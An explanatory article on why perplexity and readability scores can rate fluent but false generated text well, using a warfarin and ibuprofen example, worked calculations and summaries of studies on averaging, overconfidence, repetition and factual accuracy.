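# Why perplexity and readability scores can mislead when generated text must be accurate

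## What do perplexity, readability and accuracy mean?

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and readability scores measure how long its words and sentences are. Researchers and companies use both to judge computer-generated text, such as summaries, translations and simplified medical advice. Readers need this text to be accurate as well as easy to follow, but neither score involves comparing it with the source document or the facts.

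One small example recurs throughout. Suppose a source document contains this sentence:

> Patients taking warfarin should not take ibuprofen, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen is a common painkiller. Two computer systems rewrite the sentence for patients:

> Version A: If you take warfarin, do not take ibuprofen. Taking both makes bleeding more likely.

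> Version B: If you take warfarin, you can take ibuprofen. Taking both makes bleeding less likely.

Version A is accurate, but Version B is false and dangerous because a patient who followed it would take the two drugs together and expect to bleed less. Version B reads just as smoothly as Version A and differs from it in only three words ("you can" instead of "do not", and "less" instead of "more").

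### Tokens and perplexity

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word. After the words "Do not", a model might give "take" a probability of 0.25, "touch" a smaller one and "purple" almost none. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To score an existing text, an evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to each token.

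Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ ln p(w₁) + ln p(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) ] )

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Take the four-token text "Do not take it", with probabilities invented for the calculation:

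| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Do | 0.125 | 2.079 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| take | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| it | 0.25 | 1.386 |

The last column adds up to 5.545 and averages 1.386. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, which is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. A lower perplexity means a more predictable text, and the minimum is 1, for a text in which every token had a probability of 1.

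If "ibuprofen" replaces "it" as a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the sum rises to 8.764, the average to 2.191 and the perplexity to 8.9. One uncommon word more than doubles the score, although it would move the average less in a longer text. Researchers often report the average instead of the perplexity, calling it log-perplexity or loss.

### Measuring a model and measuring a text

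Held-out perplexity is a model's perplexity on human text that it was not trained on. On its training data, a model could do well by reproducing memorised passages. Evaluators score different models on the same text, so differences in the score come from the models. AI companies still track their systems this way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models on one fixed dataset from its own codebase. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes the same quantity in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. He says researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after this early stage of training.

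Generated-text perplexity is the perplexity that a scoring model gives to text another system produced. The scoring model is a language model that the evaluator keeps fixed, so differences in the score come from the texts. Comparing Version A with Version B by perplexity would be an example.

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) explains why scoring samples with another model became standard in research on diffusion language models. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, while a diffusion model starts from a fully corrupted sequence and refines many positions at once. Calculating the exact probability that a diffusion model gives to a particular text is infeasible, so researchers can't measure its perplexity on held-out text. Instead, they score samples of its output with an ordinary model, typically gpt2-large, from 2019. Franca and Tong report a perplexity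 of 17.1 for human-written web text and 20.7 for the output of a diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| | Held-out perplexity | Generated-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Fixed human text | Output of the system under evaluation |
| Model that supplies the probabilities | The model under evaluation | A fixed scoring model |
| Meaning of a lower score | The model predicts human text better | The scoring model finds the output more predictable |

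Held-out perplexity and generated-text perplexity share a formula but support different conclusions. Franca and Tong split the quantity inside each score into two parts. For held-out perplexity, one part is the unpredictability of the human text itself, which no model can remove, and the other is the gap between the model and that text. The unpredictability is the same for every model on the same test, so a lower score means a smaller gap, provided the models divide the text into the same tokens. For generated-text perplexity, the parts are the variety of the system's own output and the gap between that output and the scoring model. Both change from one system to the next, so a lower score can come from a closer match to the scoring model or from less varied writing. Neither part involves the source document or the facts, so a fluent but false sentence can score well.

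### Readability and fluency

A readability formula scores a text using surface features such as sentence length, word length and word frequency. Two old and common formulas, Flesch Reading Ease and the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, combine words per sentence with syllables per word (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, 2025).

Evaluators most often use generated-text perplexity as a stand-in for fluency, which is how grammatical and natural a text reads, whether or not it is true. Language models learn from human writing, so they give low probabilities to word sequences that people rarely produce, and garbled text gets a high perplexity. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) illustrate this in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* with assumed values of 18 for "It is freezing today" and 120 for the scrambled "Weather sofa tomorrow cold dog is". They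 accept perplexity as a way to detect corrupted output in communication systems that transmit the meaning of a message instead of its exact symbols, but they advise against relying on it alone because a fluent sentence can have the wrong meaning.

### Faithfulness, factuality and omission

Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is agreement with a given source document, while factuality is agreement with the world. Some researchers treat the source document as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms interchangeable. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) instead follows *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which measures factuality against knowledge of the world.

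A summary can be faithful or factual without being both. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell. A summary that reads "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful, while one that reads "water has a smell" is faithful but not factual. Version B of the warfarin sentence is neither, because it contradicts a source that was correct.

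Researchers use "hallucination" to mean any content in a summary that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues report that there is no consensus on whether a true hallucination is an error. They give the example of a news article about the London mayoral election that never mentions the year. The journalist's own summary and one computer system's summary both correctly included "2016". Maynez and colleagues defend such additions when they are true, since people also draw on what they already know when they summarise.

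How much this dispute matters depends on how often the additions are true. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators read one-sentence computer-written summaries of 500 BBC articles and judged over 90% of the information added from outside the articles to be wrong. Bao and colleagues found more harmless additions in later models. They call an unsupported statement "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic backs it up and a reader would accept it. Such statements were the worst fault in 21% of the summaries they examined from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Their sample overstates the general rate of hallucination because they chose summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed. In medical writing, the stricter standard is the safer default because patients can't easily tell true additions from false ones.

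An omission leaves out something in the source that the reader needs. It is easy to miss because everything left in the text can be correct. In an example from Tavakolian and colleagues, a system receives the request "Book a flight to Montreal tomorrow" and recovers a booking to Montreal with no date. Its precision (the share of its output that is correct) is 1, but its recall (the share of the needed details that it recovered) is only 0.5, and the booking fails. Similarly, the warfarin sentence could be rewritten as "Some combinations of medicines raise the risk of bleeding". This is true and follows from the source, but a patient who read only that would not know to avoid ibuprofen.

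Accuracy is the umbrella word for all of this. An accurate text is faithful and factual, and it has no harmful omissions.

### Intelligibility and fidelity in 1966

Evaluators have judged how well a text reads separately from how well it preserves its source since at least 1966, when *Language and Machines* was published. The report was written by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which assessed research on computer translation for the United States government. In one appendix, *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, the psychologist John B. Carroll compared three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book. He argued that a translation's two major characteristics, its intelligibility and its fidelity to the sense of the original, are conceptually independent.

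Carroll's raters first scored each English sentence for intelligibility on a nine-point scale, without looking at the original. They then read the original, or a careful English version if they knew no Russian, and scored its informativeness, meaning how much it added to what they had understood from the translation. A high informativeness score meant low fidelity, because the translation had lost or distorted something. The instructions called for a 9 whenever the original completely changed or reversed the meaning. Version B would get a 9 for intelligibility, and the warfarin source sentence would get a 9 for informativeness, the worst possible result for fidelity.

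In the actual data, the intelligibility and fidelity ratings mostly agreed. Among the raters without Russian, the human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 for intelligibility and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72, and the fidelity scores ranked the six translations in the same order. The two ratings gave different information for only a few sentences. This gives some support to using fluency as a stand-in for accuracy, but the support is narrow because the result concerns averages over whole translations, and the machine translations of the 1960s were bad enough to garble wording and meaning together. When nearly all of a system's sentences read well, intelligibility ratings do little to distinguish good translations from bad ones, and the remaining errors are more likely to resemble Version B.

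### Why evaluators use the automatic scores

Carroll's procedure was also slow. His 36 raters each worked through three 90-minute sessions, a total of 162 hours for 864 translated sentences, not counting training. A program can compute a readability score almost instantly. Generated-text perplexity takes more computing, but *Generative Frontiers* (2026) still describes it as simple and relatively undemanding, because it requires only samples from the system and one pass of those samples through the scoring model.

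Neither perplexity nor a readability score needs a reference text, meaning a human-written answer to compare the output with. Ito and colleagues explain that this is attractive because people have to write and check references, and one is often not enough because there are many good ways to express the same information. For open-ended tasks such as dialogue, it is hard even to decide what the reference should be. For judging language alone, scores that don't use references can also work better than those that do. Ito and colleagues cite a measure for grammar correction, built on GPT-2's perplexity scores, that reportedly agreed with human ratings better than two established reference-based measures. They say, though, that evaluators usually use scores based only on the output to supplement measures that compare the output with its source.

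## How can a false text get a better perplexity than a true one?

Perplexity falls whenever the tokens of a text become more probable, and a probable statement can be false.

### The scoring model usually works without the source

Evaluators normally give the scoring model only the output, not the source. After "If you take warfarin," both "do not" (Version A) and "you can" (Version B) are natural continuations, and only the source sentence shows which one is right.

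If the scoring model's training data contained many warnings about warfarin and ibuprofen, the model may assign a higher probability to Version A, the accurate text, and so give it the better perplexity. But this works only for facts that were common in the training data, not for details that appear only in the source, such as one patient's dose or the result of a new trial. An old scoring model such as gpt2-large will also lack recent facts.

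Franca and Tong point out that a system would get the lowest possible perplexity by always producing the sequence to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. A summariser that did this would ignore the source and return the same words for every document.

An evaluator can put the source before the output and calculate probabilities for the output only. Each term p(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁) then becomes p(wₖ | source, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁). With the warfarin sentence as the source, "do not" should become much more probable than "you can". This helps with short sources, but long ones are harder. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens at a time, got a perplexity comparable to that of models built for very long texts. They attribute this to local information,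 since a model can predict most words well from the words just before them. A summary of a long report could therefore get a low perplexity even if the scoring model made little use of the report.

### A common wrong detail can be more probable than a rare right one

Suppose a source tells patients to take a tablet once a week. Daily instructions are far more common than weekly ones, so after "Take one tablet once a", a scoring model might give "day" a probability of 0.6 and "week" only 0.02. If the sentence has 20 tokens and the other 19 each have a probability of 0.25, the accurate version has a perplexity of 4.54. The false version, which would have patients take seven times the intended dose, has a better (lower) perplexity of 3.83.

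The two sentences are equally fluent, and "day" is the more common word, so the scoring model correctly gives it a higher probability. But the model's probabilities reflect what texts of this kind usually contain, whereas a summary has to report what one particular document contains. An accurate summary of an unusual document will contain some improbable words, which raise its perplexity.

The effect is stronger when perplexity decides which text people see. If a system writes ten summaries and an evaluator keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, this choice will tend to favour summaries that replaced an unusual detail with a common one.

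### Averaging hides a single decisive error

Even when the scoring model gives the wrong word a very low probability, the error can have little effect on the score, because perplexity is an average over all the tokens. The table compares three 100-token texts, again with invented probabilities.

| Text | Probability of each of 99 tokens | Probability of the remaining token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
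| Accurate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| False, otherwise the same | 0.25 | 0.001 | 4.23 |
| False, slightly smoother elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.001 | 3.53 |

In the second text, the negative logarithm of the wrong token's probability is 6.908, about five times that of an ordinary token. The other 99 tokens contribute 1.386 each, so the total is 144.151, the average is 1.442 and the perplexity is 4.23. In the third text, the 99 ordinary tokens contribute only 1.204 each, so the total falls to 126.101 and the perplexity to 3.53, which is better than the accurate text's 4. The false text would match the accurate one if its ordinary tokens each had a probability of about 0.264, slightly above the 0.25 in the accurate text.

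The error is even harder to detect in a longer text. Replacing a token of probability p with one of probability q multiplies the perplexity of an n-token text by (p/q)^(1/n). Here p/q is 250, so the error raises the perplexity by 5.7% in a 100-token text but by only 0.6% in a 1,000-token text, from 4.00 to 4.02. The effect shrinks with length even though that one word might be all a reader needs.

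The same dilution can give nonsense a lower perplexity than a sensible text. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) gives the example of a short Chinese message, roughly "Auntie: Don't be too tired", with a perplexity of 17.21. Adding a long string of nonsense words in front of it lowered the perplexity to 5.85.

Checking the least probable token instead of the average would expose such an error, but it would also flag a lot of correct text, because drug names, surnames and precise figures are often improbable too. In the weekly tablet example, the least probable token in both sentences is the correct word "week".

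### A model can score well on a text it gets wrong

Held-out perplexity avoids some of these problems, but it is still an average and can favour the less accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a Google DeepMind study by Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), proves a result of this kind for a simple copying task. The model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and has to reproduce the string exactly, so there is only one right answer.

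The proof starts from an endless string, α, and a model that can correctly copy its first n bits for every length n. The model gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half. Veličković and colleagues prove that for any margin ε, however small, and for every sufficiently large length N, there is another string of N bits, β, with two properties:

- The model copies β wrongly.
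- Its log-perplexity on β is below −ln(1 − γ) + ε.

If the model is completely certain when it copies α, then γ is 0 and its log-perplexity on the strings it gets wrong approaches 0 as they get longer, so its perplexity on them approaches 1, the best possible score.

β is a long stretch of α with a single bit flipped. A theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025 shows that, for this type of model, two inputs of equal length with the same last symbol produce almost the same probabilities if they differ in a small enough fraction of positions. One flipped bit in a very long string is a small enough fraction. The model therefore responds to β as if it were α and writes the original bit where the flipped one should be. The flipped bit adds one large penalty to the sum, but dividing by N makes it negligible. If a model gives a probability of 0.999 to each bit it expects and 0.001 to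 the flipped one, its perplexity on β is 1.07 for 100 bits and 1.008 for 1,000 bits, although its copy is wrong in both cases.

The result applies to decoder-only Transformers, the standard design for language models that write from left to right. The model's method of encoding token positions must meet a mathematical condition called compactness, as most common methods do. The model must also always pick the most probable token and never give any token a probability of zero. If it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will still probably fail on β if the chance of any slip over the whole string is small.

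The most demanding assumption is that the model can copy an endless string without losing confidence, since current models have difficulty learning to copy reliably. The proof shows only that strings like β exist, not how often a model would encounter one.

Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction with a string of zeros as α and the same string with a 1 at the end as β. They tested Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, and a small Transformer they had trained on strings of up to 16 bits. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying β correctly fell sharply, while the probability of continuing α stayed high at most lengths. The log-perplexities of the two strings moved closer together. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early, but the trend was the same.

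The test also resembles the weekly tablet example. After a long row of zeros, another zero is the usual continuation, and the final 1 is unusual but correct. The model had the correct string in its input and still tended towards another zero, so supplying the source doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

Developers train language models to reduce this same average. Veličković and colleagues therefore argue that as the log-perplexity on β approaches 0, the training signal that would correct the mistake also disappears.

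### Overconfidence can cost more than inaccuracy

Averaging over many tokens is not the only difficulty. Veličković and colleagues also study questions with two possible answers, for which the model produces a single output. They assume that the model always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c, which they call its confidence, and that it is right a fraction a of the time. Its log-perplexity is then:

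log-perplexity = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

The first part comes from the questions the model answers correctly, and the second from those it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the correct answer has only the remaining probability, 1 − c. If c is 0.999, that is 0.001, and the loss on each error is 6.9 nats.

| Accuracy (a) | Confidence (c) | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.69 |
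| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 gets a better perplexity than one that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of either 0.999 or 0.6. It gets a worse perplexity than one that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.9.

Scoring models by perplexity makes sense for people who rely on the probabilities, because a probability of 0.999 is misleading if the answer is wrong one time in ten. But a patient reading a summary sees only the words, and is better served by the model that is right more often. An evaluator who chose by perplexity could pick the less accurate one.

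To map where this happens, Veličković and colleagues draw curves of equal perplexity, which show how accurate a more confident model must be to match a given starting model. Suppose the starting model is right half the time and has a confidence of 0.6. A model with a confidence of 0.9 must be right 72% of the time to match its perplexity, so one that is right 70% of the time would have a worse perplexity despite being more accurate. Many of the increases in confidence that they plot require accuracy to rise by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. As confidence approaches 1, so does the accuracy required.

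The curves can also slope the other way. If the starting model is right 90% of the time but has a confidence of only 0.6, a model with a confidence of 0.8 has the same perplexity when it is right just 76% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the perplexities would think the two equally good.

Real models are more confident in some answers than in others, so Veličković and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and tested each copy on new strings. On strings of similar length to those in training, perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with accuracy, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy on these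 long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

This result comes from one small model on one artificial task, so it can't show how often the problem arises in large language models. It does suggest that held-out perplexity is more reliable when the test text resembles the training data.

### Is averaging to blame?

Other researchers think the formula is sound and the choice of tokens is the problem. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, set out to explain why perplexity is a poor guide to how well models handle long documents. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) later reported that, in an arithmetic test on long inputs, a method for extending the length of input a model can handle cut its perplexity from over 100 to 4.39. The lower perplexity did not necessarily mean that the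 model could do the reasoning.

Fang and colleagues argue that only some tokens in a long document, which they call key tokens, show whether a model has understood it. Averaging over every token obscures how well the model predicts these. Their replacement, LongPPL, finds the key tokens by comparing each token's probability given the full preceding text with its probability given only a short stretch of that text. If the full text makes a token much more probable, the token depends on distant information. LongPPL is the perplexity over those tokens alone. In one comparison, its correlation with scores on long-document tasks was −0.96, so lower LongPPL was strongly associated with better performance.

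The invented 100-token texts show why such a filter could help. If only five tokens matter, including the wrong one, the accurate text still has a perplexity of 4.00 over those five. The smoother false text rises from 3.53 to 10.43, so it now scores worse than the accurate one.

Veličković and colleagues partly agree. Their copying result depends mainly on averaging, and they accept that LongPPL might avoid this problem because it covers far fewer tokens. But they maintain that the formula itself is also flawed, and the two-answer case supports them. Each question in that case has a single output, so there are no easy tokens to filter out, yet the less accurate model can still get the better perplexity. Both explanations can be true, since averaging hides errors in long texts and confidence can distort the comparison even for a single token.

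LongPPL also has limits outside the setting it was designed for. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested two versions of it on short chains of step-by-step reasoning and found correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The chains were too short for a correction for distant information to help much.

Applying LongPPL to generated text would raise a different problem. Fang and colleagues designed it to test models on existing text, where the key tokens are correct. In a false summary of the weekly tablet instructions, the incorrect word "day" would become less probable once the scoring model had the source. A filter that keeps only the tokens that the source makes more probable would discard the error. To find it, an evaluator would have to look for tokens that the source makes less probable, which means checking the text against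 its source.

### Perplexity as a measure of AI capability

In late 2026, held-out perplexity also became part of a policy debate about how capable AI models are, but it can't show whether any particular text a model writes is true. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company backed perplexity as the way to measure progress and described it as its "closest approximation of model IQ".

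Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and act as assistants. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

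## Does low perplexity go with good or accurate text in practice?

Among ordinary systems, those whose text has lower perplexity tend to write more fluently, but this doesn't hold when a system repeats itself. Low perplexity is a much worse guide to accuracy than to fluency, although token probabilities can help detect errors when an evaluator has the evidence or can question the model repeatedly.

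### Why repetition improves the score

Entropy measures how varied a system's output is. It is 0 if the system always produces the same text, and it rises as the system spreads its probability over more texts. Franca and Tong use it to write the two parts of generated-text perplexity as an equation. For a generating system G, a scoring model R and texts of L tokens:

L × ln(perplexity) = H(G) + D(G‖R)

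H(G) is the entropy of the system's output. D(G‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's probabilities are from the scoring model's and is 0 when they match.

Suppose only three texts are possible, each one token long, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The table compares two systems.

| System | H(G) | D(G‖R) | Sum | Perplexity |
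|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the scoring model exactly | 1.040 | 0 | 1.040 | 2.83 |
| Always produces the most probable text | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2.00 |

The repetitive system never produces two of the three texts, yet it gets the better score, because the loss of variety lowers the sum by more than the mismatch raises it. The same happens with any scoring model that doesn't give all texts equal probability. The logarithm of the perplexity is an average over the texts a system produces, and the text the scoring model rates most probable has the lowest value, so always producing that text gives the best possible score. Franca and Tong also show that the score improves with every step from matching the scoring model towards always producing that text.

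Held-out perplexity is high when a model gives almost no probability to some kinds of human writing and the test includes them. Generated-text perplexity rises when a system writes something improbable, but not when it leaves something out, so a system that never wrote about rare side effects would not get a worse score for the omission.

### Word lists that score like human writing

To see how far the weakness extends, Franca and Tong built four simple programs that need no training. They use only counts of common tokens and phrases in a collection of text:

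- Top-k picks every token at random from the k most common ones.
- Mirror-k picks the first half of a text at random in the same way, then copies it to make the second half.
- Periodic-k lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again from the top when it reaches the end.
- Phrase bank-m strings together five-token phrases from the m most common ones.

Periodic-400 always produces the same output, which begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of" and "and". On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, its perplexity was 19.6, between 17.1 for human text and 20.7 for the diffusion model Plaid. This is probably because each text is 1,024 tokens long, so the list of 400 tokens appears more than twice and the scoring model can predict the later copies from the first. Some other versions of Periodic scored between 4.73 and 7.14, much better than human text. On a collection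 of news sentences, with texts of only 128 tokens, Periodic-64 scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Variety within a text | Overlap between texts | Similarity to human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| RePlaid | 70.6 | 5.52 | 0.048 | 0.871 |
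| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |

Variety within a text is its unigram entropy, the entropy of its token frequencies. Overlap between texts is Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a system's texts share with one another. The last column is MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones and has a best score of 1. RePlaid and CoBit-M are both trained diffusion models. RePlaid has far worse perplexity, but its output is much more like human text.

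### Why diversity checks don't solve the problem

Researchers often report unigram entropy alongside perplexity to catch text that keeps using the same few words. Periodic-400 scores higher than human text on this measure because it uses its 400 tokens almost equally often. Unigram entropy measures variety only within each text, so it can't show whether a system produces the same text every time.

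Overlap between texts exposes Periodic-400, and so does position-wise entropy, which measures how much the token at each position varies from one text to the next and is 0 for Periodic. Franca and Tong tried dividing perplexity by the exponential of the position-wise entropy, but Mirror beat every trained diffusion model on this adjusted score. Mirror copies the first half of a text into the second half, which makes the second half easy to predict. The copying doesn't change the variety at each position, so the adjustment stays as large as it would be for random tokens.

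A full correction would subtract the entropy of complete texts, which researchers can't estimate from a practical number of samples. With about 50,000 possible tokens at each of 1,024 positions, nearly every text in a sample of 1,024 texts is unique, so the simplest entropy estimate would be about the same whether the system could produce millions of texts or billions. Even with a perfect correction, the measure wouldn't penalise a system for the kinds of text it never writes.

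*Generative Frontiers* proposes comparing systems at many settings instead of one. Most systems have a temperature setting that controls how random their choices are, and lowering it reduces entropy. If entropy per token falls by 0.3 and the divergence from the scoring model stays the same, perplexity drops by about 26%. In a comparison of three diffusion models, small changes in temperature reversed the ranking, even though none of the outputs had abnormal unigram entropy. Plotting perplexity against unigram entropy for every setting shows which system has the lower perplexity at equal variety.

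This is fairer than comparing single scores, but it assumes that unigram entropy ranks systems in the same order as the entropy of complete texts. Periodic-400 violates that assumption because it has the highest unigram entropy in Franca and Tong's tests but produces only one text. They recommend reporting an AI judge's preferences together with unigram entropy, position-wise entropy, and several comparisons with a collection of human text. That would catch all four simple programs, but it wouldn't show whether a summary matched its source, because none of these measures uses the source.

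### Does lower perplexity go with better writing?

Perplexity carries some information about fluency. Franca and Tong asked nine people to compare 35-word openings of texts from 12 trained systems and from human authors, and calculated ratings from 300 comparisons. The rank correlation between low perplexity and high human ratings for the 12 systems, calculated from the published scores, is 0.66. For the AI judge they recommend, it is 0.67. The two systems people rated highest had perplexities of 22.0 and 20.7, and the two they rated lowest had perplexities of about 110. The main exception was CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity of the 12 but the ninth-best human rating. Each system appeared in only a few dozen comparisons, so these rankings are approximate.

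*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) found no link between perplexity and fluency, with a rank correlation of 0 across 48 combinations of model and method. The methods were ways of making a language model write about a chosen topic, including prompts, extra training and activation steering, which alters the model's internal values as it writes. An AI judge rated fluency from 0 to 2. Its ratings had a kappa of 0.62 with those of human raters, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

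The two studies probably disagree because their systems failed in different ways. Weak diffusion models tend to produce garbled text, which gets a high perplexity. Steering often produced repetition, which gets a low perplexity. For example, a model that was supposed to write about carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Extra training had the opposite effect, leading one model to write "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but hard to predict.

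Macocco and colleagues got a much better correlation, 0.81, from the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The ratio works well when repetition is the main fault. But 100 different words in random order would get the highest possible ratio, 1, so evaluators can't rely on it alone either.

Researchers had noticed well before this that very probable text can be bad. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared methods that search for the most probable continuation with nucleus sampling, which picks at random from a small set of likely tokens. According to Veličković and colleagues' summary, nucleus sampling produced better text with lower likelihood. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that text with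 a very high likelihood is often surprisingly poor, an effect known as the likelihood trap.

Length and punctuation also distort the score. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 large to score 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and 187.9 separately but 60.6 together. A system that writes longer summaries can therefore get a lower perplexity even if its writing has not improved.

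Wang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the passages. Repeating the last ten tokens once cut the average perplexity from 412 to 36, and repeating them 12 times cut it to 4.8. A few very high scores inflated the original average, but the effect was widespread, since a single repeat raised perplexity for only 2.4% of passages. In a separate test, removing the last punctuation mark, which barely affects a reader, raised the average from 169 to 280.

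Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, studied written explanations of why an AI system made a prediction. They report that tautological text, which explains nothing, can match or beat real explanations on measures that use only token probabilities or word frequencies.

### Perplexity and the share of correct claims

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity with accuracy directly in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. Differential privacy is a training method that limits the influence of each training example and adds noise, so that a model can't reveal much about any one of them. Earlier studies often used perplexity to judge how well models trained this way still worked. Ramesh and colleagues asked whether the models also made more false statements.

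They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose original training data contains nothing written after 2020. They trained it further on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 231 on science and 124 on AI chosen because they were new to the model. They trained one version without privacy protection and two with privacy budgets of 16 and 8, where a smaller budget means stricter protection and more noise. Each version then wrote articles from the titles of existing ones, usually in 80 to 90 words.

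The accuracy measure was FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and reports the percentage that a checking model finds supported, in this case by the real Wikipedia article.

| Version of GPT-J | Science articles | AI articles |
|---|---|---|
| Further training, no privacy protection | 56.1% | 37.7% |
| Privacy budget of 16 | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Privacy budget of 8 | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| No further training | 52.1% | 32.9% |

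Ramesh and colleagues then compared the unprotected version with the private version that had a budget of 16. On many science topics, the private model's articles had lower average perplexity, although the unprotected model was more accurate overall. This reversal is weak evidence because the accuracy difference on these topics was only 2.5 percentage points. The results for individual articles are more telling, since lower perplexity did not predict higher accuracy. Some articles with low perplexity contained mostly unsupported claims, and some with high perplexity were largely correct.

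One title was "AlphaEvolve", the name of an AI system. The unprotected model correctly described it as a model but got its use wrong. Both private models described a video game, and one repeatedly mentioned its two types of enemies. Sentences about a video game can be easy to predict even when the subject is wrong, so perplexity doesn't reveal the error. A model that has learned less about a topic may also use more common phrases, while a better-informed one uses specific names and terms that raise its perplexity. Ramesh and colleagues did not test this explanation. Length is unlikely to explain the private models' lower perplexity, because their articles were slightly shorter and shorter texts usually have higher perplexity.

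Accuracy was also lower when developers applied privacy protection from the start of training. In VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters trained this way, 39.5% of claims on science topics and 43.2% on AI topics were supported. The figures for Gemma 3 1B, a comparable model without the protection, were 50.4% and 51.9%.

Five computer science graduate students checked a sample of the AI articles, because the checking model could be wrong. Ramesh and colleagues picked 15 topics on which both the unprotected model and the model with a budget of 16 had scored at least 50%, and 15 on which both had scored below 50%. Two students rated each claim as correct, incorrect or unclear, and as supported or unsupported by the Wikipedia article.

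| | Unprotected model | Privacy budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported, higher-scoring articles | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Claims supported, lower-scoring articles | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Average correctness, higher-scoring articles | 0.51 | 0.43 |
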